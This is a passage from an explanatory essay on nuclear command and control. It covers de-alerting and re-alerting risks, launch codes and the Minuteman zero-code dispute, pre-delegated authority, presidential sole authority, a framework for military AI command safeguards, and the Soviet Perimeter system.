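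However, a promise to wait leaves the missiles able to launch. Podvig notes that a government could reverse it immediately if the warning looked serious enough, for example if sensors reported a large-scale attack. The promise is therefore weakest against the most convincing false alarms. The same is true of the 1994 agreement in which the two countries removed targeting data from their missiles. It helps if a missile is launched by accident, but gives a president no more time to assess a warning.

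Some proposals try to make a delay harder to abandon. Andrew Brown wants the president to order the military to plan and rehearse retaliation over several days, with forces held back in the meantime. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) would take land-based missiles off high alert and remove the rapid-launch options from American war plans. A president could still demand a quick launch, but the military would not have planned or practised one.

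Winnefeld's "decide under attack" proposal would keep the president's decision quick but delay its effect. As Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues describe it in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), the president could respond to a warning by ordering some or all of the forces to carry out a strike later. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president or cut communications, the forces would still carry out the strike. The president would no longer have to choose between launching at once and risking the ability to retaliate.

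Under this arrangement, a delayed order leads to a launch unless the president cancels it. There is still a human in the loop, because a person authorised the launch, but the president is now close to being a human on the loop. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could exploit this by faking an attack convincingly on several warning systems, waiting for the delayed order and then cutting the president off before he or she could cancel it. They answer that the delay gives officials time to find another channel, and that no bombs would have destroyed the alternatives. The scheme would be safer if crews also had to confirm a nuclear explosion before acting. Falcone and colleagues mention an explosion as one kind of evidence to wait for, but do not require it.

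Delaying a launch decision also requires that enough weapons survive an attack during the delay. Falcone and colleagues cite Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. The attack would also empty many Russian silos, leaving fewer targets for the surviving American warheads. If these simulations are right, the original reason for launching under attack has largely disappeared.

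The proposals differ greatly in how fast a government could undo them:

| Measure | What a government must do to undo it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned safety switches | Send technicians to every silo | Hours or more |
| Missing guidance units or other parts | Bring the parts back and refit them | Hours to days |
| Warheads in separate storage | Transport the warheads and mount them | Days to months |
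| Missiles without targets | Send new targeting data | Seconds to minutes |
| Policy against launching on warning | Give a contrary order | Seconds to minutes |
| Decide under attack | Order an immediate launch instead | Seconds to minutes |

The estimate for stored warheads comes from Podvig's account of reserve forces, and the others are rough judgements based on the work involved. The difference between hours and minutes matters most because a state can reverse any of the procedural measures while an incoming missile is in flight, but probably none of the physical ones. That makes the physical measures better protection against a false alarm but a greater worry in a crisis.

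### Lowering alert in secret

Podvig's own proposal is meant to create a physical delay without inviting a surprise attack. The United States and Russia would each keep their forces off alert most of the time, but return them to alert at intervals and never reveal their status. An enemy could not tell when the missiles were unready, so it would have to assume that they were always ready.

Under the proposal, disabling a missile prevents its accidental launch even if the other side does not know about it. Inspectors are needed only if a government also wants to reassure its rival. Podvig's earlier memo, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2004), gives the example of submarines that stay out of range of their targets. A government could announce that it was doing this without revealing where the submarines were. Land-based missiles are harder to take out of action in this way.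 Podvig thinks they could be disabled and restored covertly, but says that designing the method may require secret knowledge of the command system.

Barrett and colleagues estimate that halving the time on alert would roughly halve the risk, but they assume that the alert schedule does not depend on events. A real government would probably put its forces on alert as soon as a crisis began. It would then lose the protection during crises, which account for about half of the mean risk in their model. Secrecy could also fail. A rival that learned when the missiles were off alert would know when to strike, though hidden submarines would limit what it could gain.

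Podvig also opposed helping Russia repair its early-warning system, one of the most popular alternatives. In 1998 Russia and the United States agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share warning data, but it never opened. Podvig argued that Russian officers would doubt their system's alarms because they knew how poor it was, whereas American officers might believe a false alarm because their system was so good. Better sensors would produce fewer false alarms, but officers would be more likely to believe them. Petrov's distrust of his satellites fits this argument, but the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are partly evidence against it, since working sensors exposed those errors.

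### The race to restore readiness

A state with de-alerted weapons has to decide when to make them ready again. Suppose two rivals each need 24 hours to do this, and one starts six hours before the other. Once the first state finishes, it can fire for six hours while its rival cannot. If the rival depends on the disabled missiles to retaliate, the first state may be tempted to strike before the six hours are up. Each side can foresee this, so each has a reason to start early and will read the other's preparations as a sign of attack.

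The strategist Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Neither side may want a war, but each may strike because it believes the other is about to, and knows the other is thinking the same way. Ford compares a race to put weapons back on alert to the mobilisations of 1914, when Germany's war plan required it to move before Russia's larger army was ready.

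In Ford's account, supporters of de-alerting want more minutes between a warning and a launch, while opponents want more days between the start of a crisis and the moment when a leader has to take a step that looks like preparation for war. A president whose missiles are always on alert can wait through a crisis without touching them. If the warheads are in storage, the president has to order trucks to carry them to the silos, perhaps while diplomats are still talking.

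Inspections do not solve this problem. If each side can see that the other's missiles are disabled, it can also see when crews begin to restore them, and may race to restore its own. If neither side can check, each has a reason to keep a few missiles secretly on alert in case the other is cheating. In Ford's worst case, both sides secretly bypass the delay and each believes that the other has not. One then attacks, thinking the other cannot retaliate, and the other fires back with its hidden missiles.

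Re-alerting would also have to take both sides about the same time, which is hard to arrange when one relies mostly on submarines and the other mostly on land-based missiles. A rule requiring submarines to return to port to collect their warheads would hurt the United States more. Ford notes that even Blair conceded that rivals might rush to re-alert in a crisis.

American governments have repeatedly accepted this objection. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both campaigned on taking missiles off "hair-trigger" alert, but both left them on alert once in office. The Bush administration denied in its 2002 posture review that the forces were on a hair trigger. The Obama administration examined lower alert rates for its 2010 review and concluded that they could give an adversary a reason to attack before re-alerting was complete. In 2013 it told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching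 under attack, but to keep the ability to do so.

### Whether a quick launch deters anyone

A country gains much less from winning a re-alerting race if the loser can still retaliate. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that American submarines at sea would remain a strong deterrent even with every land-based missile off alert, so the United States should take those missiles off alert without waiting for Russia. Under the group's plan, the United States would also not return them to high alert in a crisis, so it would not take part in a re-alerting race. However, an adversary would have to believe that the United States would keep to this plan, and a president could change it.

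The argument is weaker for Russia, which depends more on land-based missiles. But Russia may give up less by waiting, because it gets less warning. Podvig calculated, from the sensors of 2006, that the United States would usually have confirmation from both satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before the first warhead landed, while Russia would have it only 10 to 17 minutes before. Podvig believes that Soviet planners responded by assuming that an attack would come only in a crisis, when they would disperse mobile launchers and submarines and move leaders into bunkers. If he is right, some of the dangerous race already exists, and de-alerting would add to it.

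Launch on warning may also deter less than its supporters assume. In the dispute over missile defence, Senator William Fulbright argued that nothing would deter an enemy more than the knowledge that missiles would be launched at once. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that this would make war by mistake more likely. Herman Kahn, another strategist and not a supporter of disarmament, doubted that the threat would work, since an enemy might defeat the warning system or might not believe that a president would act on a warning that could be false. US Strategic Command, which defends the present posture, makes the more modest claim that the option complicates an enemy's planning.

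Both views can be right about the same option. Uncertainty over whether the silos will be empty probably deters an attacker a little, but it matters less to one that already expects retaliation from submarines. The option is worth most to a state that doubts its submarines or its ability to communicate with them. Ford would therefore leave the weapons alone, strengthen the command links and build missile defences, so that a president could wait. Stronger links would help whatever the other side did, but missile defences might leave it less time to decide. Podvig reports that observers widely believed Russia was relying more on launch on warning partly because of American defences.

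### Weighing one risk against the other

De-alerting lowers one risk and may raise another. Let M be the yearly probability of a launch caused by a false alarm, and A the yearly probability of a deliberate attack. A delay lowers the total risk if

M before − M after > A after − A before.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the rule and are not estimates:

| | False-alarm launch | Deliberate attack | Total per year |
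|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Delay, with a small rise in attack risk | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Delay, with a large rise in attack risk | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The delay lowers false-alarm risk by 0.3 percentage points, so it reduces the overall risk of war only if the risk of attack stays below 0.4%. If the delay doubled the risk of attack to 0.2%, the chance of at least one war over thirty years would fall from about 16% to about 11%. If it multiplied the risk of attack by six, to 0.6%, that chance would rise to about 21%.

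This rule treats the two kinds of war as equally bad. If a deliberate first strike did twice as much harm as a mistaken launch, the delay's expected harm would equal its expected benefit at an attack risk of only 0.25%. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are small enough to add together and that the delay does not change the risk of war in any other way.

The delay is less beneficial if the state abandons it in a crisis, when the re-alerting race would make it most harmful. Suppose that half of the 0.5% false-alarm risk comes from crises, and that the delay prevents three-fifths of false-alarm launches whenever it is in force. If the government restores full alert at the start of every crisis, the delay reduces only the calm half of the risk, from 0.25% to 0.1%. The total reduction shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15 percentage points, and the break-even attack risk drops from 0.4% to 0.25%.

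A delay does more to reduce the risk of launching on a false alarm if serious alarms are common, officers have little time to resolve them and leaders are inclined to believe them. It does little for a state that would wait for explosions anyway, as Soviet commanders probably would have done in 1983. The danger of delaying during a real attack depends largely on what the enemy could destroy in the meantime. A state with submarines on patrol and reliable ways to communicate with them exposes mainly its silos. One that keeps most of its warheads in a few known places might expose nearly everything.

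The adversary's response also affects both terms. A delay in the United States directly reduces only the chance that the United States will launch by mistake. It could also make Russian officers less likely to believe a false alarm, if they know that American missiles are not ready to fire. They can know this only if the delay is visible, but a visible delay can also start a race. Podvig's secret version avoids the race but gives up the effect on Russian officers.

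Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. American alarm records give a rough basis for estimating the risk from false alarms, but there is almost no basis for estimating how much a delay would tempt an enemy. The inequality is still useful because it includes both risks, so governments that reject a delay because a re-alerting race is possible, and advocates who justify one by listing false alarms, must also say how large they think the other risk is.

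### An experiment with fifteen minutes to decide

The value of a delay also depends on how readily a president would launch on a warning, which was the weakest input in Barrett and colleagues' model. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt studied this by putting other people in the president's place. In their virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, a participant learns that missiles are on their way and has about fifteen minutes to decide whether to launch the country's own land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. The participant receives information rapidly and is given three retaliatory options. The simulation ends with a military aide showing the launch codes, and leaves open what happens next.

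Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations, then interviewed participants and deposited the transcripts as *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025).

The great majority chose one of the three strikes. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a December 2021 newspaper report, Kütt said of the results so far that "only very few decided not to respond", but he gave no final percentage. Weiner said that people had wanted more information but felt pressure to decide without it. The researchers concluded that a real president might not weigh costs and benefits the way American nuclear policy assumes.

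The participants were not presidents, and they knew nobody would die. The list of options probably mattered too. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner found that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" appeared among the choices. Those who switched had otherwise tended to pick the strike with the fewest casualties. Some of the people who launched in the simulation may therefore have wanted an option they were not offered. The result is still relevant because a real president would also choose from a list that other people had written.

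The high share of launches is consistent with the fear that short deadlines lead to mistaken retaliation, but it does not show how many participants would have held back if given a day to think. It also cannot replace the model's one-in-three chance that a leader would launch, because the participants began with an attack warning that real officers would already have tried to disprove.

The survey suggests an inexpensive reform. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that "do not launch" and "pause and verify" be printed on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. This would leave every missile as ready to launch as before, so it could not start a race to put missiles back on alert. But it would not help if a president read the page and still believed a false alarm.

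### Alert policy after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads but did not restrict how quickly either side could launch them, so its expiry did not in itself shorten the time either has to decide.

The United States has kept its bombers off daily alert since 1991, but nearly all of its land-based missiles and several submarines at sea have remained ready to fire. The Biden administration's 2022 posture review kept the option to launch under attack but stated that the country did not rely on it. Russia has never disclosed how far it relies on launch on warning. The doctrine it published in November 2024 allows, but does not require, Russia to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory or that of its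 allies, before any of them explode.

Both countries therefore appear to have kept missiles on alert and the option to launch on warning when New START ended. Neither publishes enough about its daily practice for outsiders to notice a modest change.

The end of New START makes verified de-alerting harder. The treaty gave inspectors the right to count the warheads on deployed missiles, and a deal to store those warheads could have built on that right. Inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. With no cap on deployed warheads, each side may also return reserve warheads to its missiles, which would give the other more reason to fear an attack on its silos. Podvig's proposal to lower alert levels secretly needs no treaty, and neither does an American decision to drop rapid launch from its war plans. Either country could lower its alert level secretly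 without the other doing so, and its rival would still have to plan as though every missile were ready.

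## Launch codes and delegated authority in the United States

De-alerting would protect mainly against a president who believes a false alarm. The United States has done more to prevent launches that no president ordered, using coded locks and a rule that nobody may handle a nuclear weapon alone. No adversary is known to have defeated these safeguards, but American commanders and presidents have weakened them, usually because they feared that a genuine order would not get through.

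### Locks, codes and the second person

A permissive action link is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear weapons handbook, nobody can arm or launch a weapon with such a lock without entering a prescribed code. Advanced versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, so a thief cannot keep guessing. An older department manual, *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), says only that such measures can "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

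Modern warheads also contain a safety switch that opens only on a signal showing human intent. The weapon cannot store this signal, so a person has to enter it. The switch protects against accidents such as a lightning strike or a fire, while the lock is meant to stop unauthorised people from using the weapon.

News reports often refer to "the nuclear codes" as if there were one set, but several codes do different jobs:

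| Safeguard | Where it works | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | In or on the weapon | Someone who has seized a weapon and tries to arm it |
| President's personal code | On the call between the president and the Pentagon | An impostor ordering a launch |
| Unlock code | In the equipment that launches the missile or releases the bomb | A crew firing without an order from above |
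| Two-person rule | Wherever people have access to a weapon or its controls | One person acting alone |

In an interview carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017), Blair said that the military holds every code in the launch order. The president's own code does not unlock anything, so the president's control over the Pentagon's command centre depends on rules and obedience rather than on a secret that only the president knows.

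The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present, each of whom must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A Minuteman crew first enables the missile with a code, which an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol. The crew then casts a "launch vote". *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) reports that ten people control a squadron of fifty missiles and that two votes are enough to launch. An unlock code shows that an order came from above, and the second person protects against a colleague misusing the code.

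Crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers all need a code from outside before they can fire. The warheads themselves are not always locked. Bombs have locks, but Blair and colleagues say technicians unlock missile warheads before fitting them to the missile, and older accounts say naval warheads at sea have no such locks. In either case, the code that protects a missile ready to fire is the one in the launch equipment.

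### Why the locks took so long

The locks were first meant to keep American weapons in Europe under American control. Around 1960, congressional inspectors visited allied airfields and found an aircraft ready to take off with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit locks. In June 1962 he ordered locks for every weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it (*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*).

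In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) attributes the locks to the danger that an ally or an advancing Soviet army might capture a weapon, and argues that they had nothing to do with rogue American launch officers. Capture was probably the main concern, but the documents show that officials also wanted to stop "a psychotic attempt to fire one" of the weapons, and Kennedy's order covered American units as well.

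The armed forces resisted the locks because they feared that a fault or a missing code would stop them from firing in a war. Some commanders also thought that the extra complexity would make the threat of retaliation less believable. They accepted the locks partly because locked weapons could go closer to the front without the risk that an enemy could use them after capture. Even so, when two NATO members fought each other in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many short-range weapons in Europe still had no locks. Fitting the remaining locks took two more years. The worry about blocked orders persists, and the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) lists "denial of authorized use" as a threat alongside unauthorised use.

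The navy resisted coded devices longest because an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine, and because radio contact with one was unreliable, so a captain waiting for a code might never receive it. The navy relied instead on a procedure that needed several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. In 1992 a committee chaired by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick examined coded devices for nuclear weapons at sea. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994*, recommended fitting them to every nuclear weapon system by 1997. Submarines received theirs in 1996 or 1997, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), about 35 years after Kennedy's order.

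The same committee studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch, which would have given a president a last chance to correct a mistake. Its detailed recommendations remain secret, and NTI found little public information on whether the Pentagon acted on them.

### The eight zeros

The best-known dispute about the locks concerns Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), Blair, who had served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, describes asking Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, about the locks. McNamara answered confidently, but according to Blair, Strategic Air Command had set the locks to zeros, so every crew already had the code.

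The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether this was true. The Pentagon denied that anyone had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual shows the panel that unlocked the missiles, with eight small dials all at zero, and gives zero as their normal setting. In its launch checklist, a crew member turns a switch on this panel, but there is no step for entering a code. The 1978 checklist has this step, and Blair found no earlier mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

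According to its official history for 1977, Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. This meant more frequent shifts, so the command decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. To make that safe, it had to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. From then on, the code would arrive only with a launch order.

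The denial might be narrowly true. The 1973 manual describes the switch as releasing a "secure code" to another panel, so the zeros may have been only the dial setting, while the electronic signal was something else. The document sent to Congress also showed the newer panel without mentioning that it had replaced an older one. But the official history establishes that before 1977, whatever the digits were, the crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles without hearing from their superiors.

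Bellovin thinks Blair's 2004 article confuses the lock inside a warhead with the controls on the missile launcher. He is right about the terminology, but Blair's finding still holds because the launcher controls were the ones that could have stopped a crew from launching. Bellovin is not surprised that the codes were set to zeros, given how much the Pentagon worried about malfunctions.

The organisation that owned the safeguard had bypassed it. The locks were installed, so a defence secretary who asked whether Minuteman had them could truthfully have been told yes. The two-person rule had also weakened. Blair writes that crew members had been sleeping on shift, against the rules, long before 1977, and that the Air Force had ignored it. The real code was introduced as a by-product of a plan to cut staff, to compensate for the command's upcoming official relaxation of the two-person rule.

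These weaknesses had no consequences, as far as anyone outside the government can tell. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), knows of no near miss involving an unauthorised launch. This is good evidence that the crews were reliable, but little evidence that the lock worked, because it could not have stopped them from launching without authorisation.

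### A second route to launch

Presidents also gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons without a presidential order. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower approved such use if an attack left no time to obtain a decision from the president or a successor. By the end of 1959, commanders had received written instructions. The National Security Archive (2020) has published declassified documents on this "pre-delegated" use.

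When Kennedy took office, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that under existing instructions a commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place. Lyndon Johnson narrowed them in 1968 so that they no longer allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Whether any recent president has signed similar instructions is not public.

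Delegation made a decapitation strike less useful to the Soviet Union. A delegated launch would still have complied on paper with the rule that only the president could order one, because the president had signed the delegation, but a general would have made the actual decision.

Delegated authority is useless without the codes, so a state that wants to be able to use its weapons after losing its leader must also distribute the codes. Blair and colleagues think the codes could spread quickly in a limited nuclear war. If the president orders a small strike, crews normally receive a selective unlock code, which works only for particular missiles and targets. But a president about to board a helicopter, unsure whether communications will last, has good reason to approve further strikes in advance or to release a universal code that unlocks everything.

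The universal code would go to all launch crews and command posts at once. The Pentagon and Strategic Command could then order more strikes without the president, and a submarine crew that had lost contact could fire its remaining missiles without anyone's permission. If the fighting stopped, the code would still work until someone replaced it. Replacing it often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines need days or weeks to return to port.

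The locks are therefore strongest before the first shot and weakest just afterwards, when a president trying to limit the war would most need them. Much of this account depends on the authors' knowledge of secret procedures, so outsiders cannot check every detail. They recommend that the United States rely less on limited nuclear strikes, because they doubt that any command system could be flexible enough to fight a limited nuclear war and still rule out unauthorised launches.

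### The president's own order

None of these safeguards applies to the president. A reckless order from a real president passes every check.

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons was originally a safeguard. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that there be no more atomic attacks without his explicit approval. The historian Wellerstein (2019) explains in *NC3 Decision Making* that officials saw civilian authority as a check on generals who might be too ready to use the new weapon. Wellerstein thinks they were probably right at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times rejected more warlike military advice. The arrangement offers no protection against a president who wants to launch.

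No American law sets out a procedure for using nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president transfer them from civilian to military custody but did not specify who may order their use. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) derives the president's authority from the constitutional role of commander in chief.

The main check people cite is refusal by the military. Officers must obey legal orders from a competent authority, but the Congressional Research Service says they could question whether a strike is necessary, proportionate and able to distinguish soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require. In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing on the president's authority, the first by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. Wellerstein did not find the testimony reassuring.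 The witnesses treated refusal as a narrow matter of the laws of war, and there seemed to be no formal procedure to follow if a president insisted.

A dangerous launch order could come in the middle of a real crisis, from a president encouraged by aggressive advisers, and look lawful enough to the officer who receives it. People who count on officers to refuse unlawful orders usually imagine a president who orders a strike out of nowhere, which Wellerstein considers a poor model of how people make bad decisions. Letting generals veto a launch order would also weaken civilian control, which sole authority was meant to ensure.

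The military also trains and tests its crews to carry out orders. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a 2020 Strategic Command instruction on this testing. It requires each service to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and act on it within the time limit, which includes the time spent operating the locks. Hayes (2026) points out in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that the resulting figures are of little use for judging how well the system prevents a launch that should not happen. An officer who hesitated over a lawful order would presumably count as a failure.

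Several proposals would require the president to get someone else's agreement before ordering a nuclear first strike. Whitlark (2019) cites bills introduced in both chambers of Congress in 2017 that would have barred a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Whitlark also cites a proposal by the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman that would require the defence secretary to certify that a first-strike order was valid and the attorney general to certify that it was legal.

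Like any extra check, requiring a second official to approve a launch would prevent some wrongful strikes but also block some justified ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two officials would approve a wrongful strike 10 percent of the time and would be unreachable or unwilling 5 percent of the time when a strike was justified. If they judged independently, requiring both would cut wrongful approvals from 10 percent to 1 percent but raise the share of justified strikes blocked from 5 percent to almost 10 percent. In practice, wrongful approvals would fall by less, because presidents choose their defence secretaries and can dismiss them, so the two judgements would not be fully independent.

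Requiring a second official's consent poses the greatest risk in retaliation, when there may be only minutes to find that official. An enemy might also try to kill the official to prevent a launch. Wellerstein suggests that authority could revert to one person in defined emergencies. Both problems are less serious for a first strike, since the president chooses the moment and can usually wait. But requiring consent only for first strikes would not prevent a launch based on a false alarm, because a president who believed that missiles were on their way would regard the launch as retaliation.

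The president still needs no one else's approval to order a nuclear strike. Dumbacher reports that 61 percent of Americans are uncomfortable with this sole authority, but that few members of Congress have signed on to bills limiting first strikes and that the bills look unlikely to pass. Changes to the president's authority to order retaliation seem even less likely.

### Which safeguards governments choose to build

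Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, offers an explanation for this pattern. The article, published by the research organisation Forethought, is about armed forces that replace officers with AI systems, and it takes nuclear command as a precedent. Torges divides the safeguards of nuclear states into three types:

- *Integrity of command* ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, for example through coded authentication.
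- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one compromised part can reach.
- *Soundness of command* checks the order itself, by requiring more than one party to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

Integrity and containment protect the commander's control from outsiders and disloyal subordinates, so commanders have good reason to want them. Soundness limits the commander, who usually has to agree to the limit. Torges therefore expects states to build integrity and containment readily and to resist soundness.

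The American record supports the second half of this prediction better than the first. No president has accepted a second vote, and refusing an order on legal grounds remains an informal check with an uncertain outcome. But unlock codes, a clear example of integrity, did not work on Minuteman missiles until 1977 or reach submarines until 1996 or 1997.

The delay makes more sense if "the commander" is several people with different interests. An unlock code assures a president that nobody else can start a nuclear war, but it limited Strategic Air Command's own power to act, because its crews could not fire if they lost contact with Washington. The command removed the code from its launch centres only when doing so let it save on crews. Torges's argument about incentives then still holds, but it applies to each organisation that has to install a safeguard, not only to the person at the top.

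Eisenhower's instructions are harder to reconcile with the argument. The safeguards protected his control as commander, but he gave part of it away because he feared a surprise attack. The universal unlock code would similarly weaken containment by removing the limit on what a single crew could launch. A president may want orders to be genuine and failures to stay small, yet give up both protections when an enemy seems able to cut communications with the forces.

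Congress is the most likely source of a check that a president does not want. Its inspectors helped bring about the locks on nuclear weapons in Europe, but Kennedy wanted those locks too. A president could veto a bill requiring a second vote for a launch, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto.

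## The Soviet Perimeter system and calls for an American one

Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to retaliate in case the president could not give the order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its own leaders by building Perimeter, a backup command system also known as the Dead Hand. If a nuclear attack cut off the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles.

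The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a decapitation strike. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact, according to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009). Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, believed that the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. He said so in an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-funded study (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

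Centralised control made the problem worse. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a Russian system in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase for sending launch codes. The missile forces need codes from at least two of them. This is a stricter check than the American president faces, but a strike that killed all three would leave nobody to send a valid order.

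### How Perimeter is reported to work

Thompson's account relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system. It has five steps:

1. A senior official switches Perimeter on during a crisis. Until then it lies dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work. If they do, and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down, because someone who can order retaliation is presumably alive.
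4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers decide to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and transmit the order by radio.

The rockets transmit for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2004 book that Podvig edited. Missiles in silos could then launch without action by their crews. Nobody after the officers in the bunker could stop a Perimeter launch, whereas an American order has to pass through crews who turn keys and cast votes.

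The best physical evidence for the system is a test that US intelligence tracked on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructed it from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes, which allowed the station to order a launch by itself. The station then triggered a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka. The test showed that the relay worked, but not whether the officers in the bunker had a real choice.

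### What participants have said about the final step

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a person has to approve a launch by Perimeter. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises some of the conflicting testimony.

| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | Sensors would trigger the command rockets, and nobody had to push a button |
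| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said he and his staff designed the sensor trigger | The chief of the General Staff rejected the trigger, so it never came into being |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military explored automatic systems but stopped because they were dangerous and unreliable |
| Valery Yarynich | Former colonel who helped build Perimeter | The high command rejected the automatic designs, and the people in the bunker can launch but do not have to |

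Others besides Korobushin described an automatic system. Burr and Savranskaya report that several interviewees said the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger, though only for use in crises. But Surikov directly contradicted Korobushin. Hines and colleagues record Surikov as saying that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected the trigger on Korobushin's own advice. Surikov had no obvious reason to deny that his design had entered service. Both interview records are summaries based on notes, so the interviewers may also have confused a description of the design with a description of what was built.

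The 2004 chapter also concludes that the automatic version was apparently never deployed. In the original plan, a leader could activate Perimeter after an early warning, and the rockets would launch after a set time unless someone sent an order to stop. This would have put a human on the loop. The planners dropped this plan partly because they feared that a stop order might not get through.

The dispute is not fully settled. Burr and Savranskaya note that Blair and the military analyst Steven Zaloga have described the automatic trigger as operational. In his 1993 article, Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" but that everything else was automated. Yarynich's and Blair's accounts could describe the same team at the same controls, but they differ on whether the team's orders allow it to refuse.

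Much of the rest is inferred from a few sources. The 2004 chapter acknowledges that almost no information is available about the Russian command system, and it draws mainly on earlier work by Blair and articles by Yarynich and others. It describes Perimeter as a reserve communication channel, not a separate decision-making machine. In its account, a central or reserve command centre may retaliate without the leader if contact is lost, sensors have recorded nuclear explosions and the leader has given permission beforehand.

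Perimeter's status in 2026 is uncertain. Ryabikhin reports that the Russian defence ministry's website dates the system to 1986, and that the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the missile forces' main staff, has said that Russia has modernised it, according to *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about Russian defence policy. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin urged officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading the nuclear command system. Some version of Perimeter therefore probably still exists, but these statements do not establish how it works now or who makes the final decision. Ryabikhin also mentions a claim that artificial intelligence software runs the central part, but describes it as unconfirmed.

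### Why a doomsday machine might make leaders more patient

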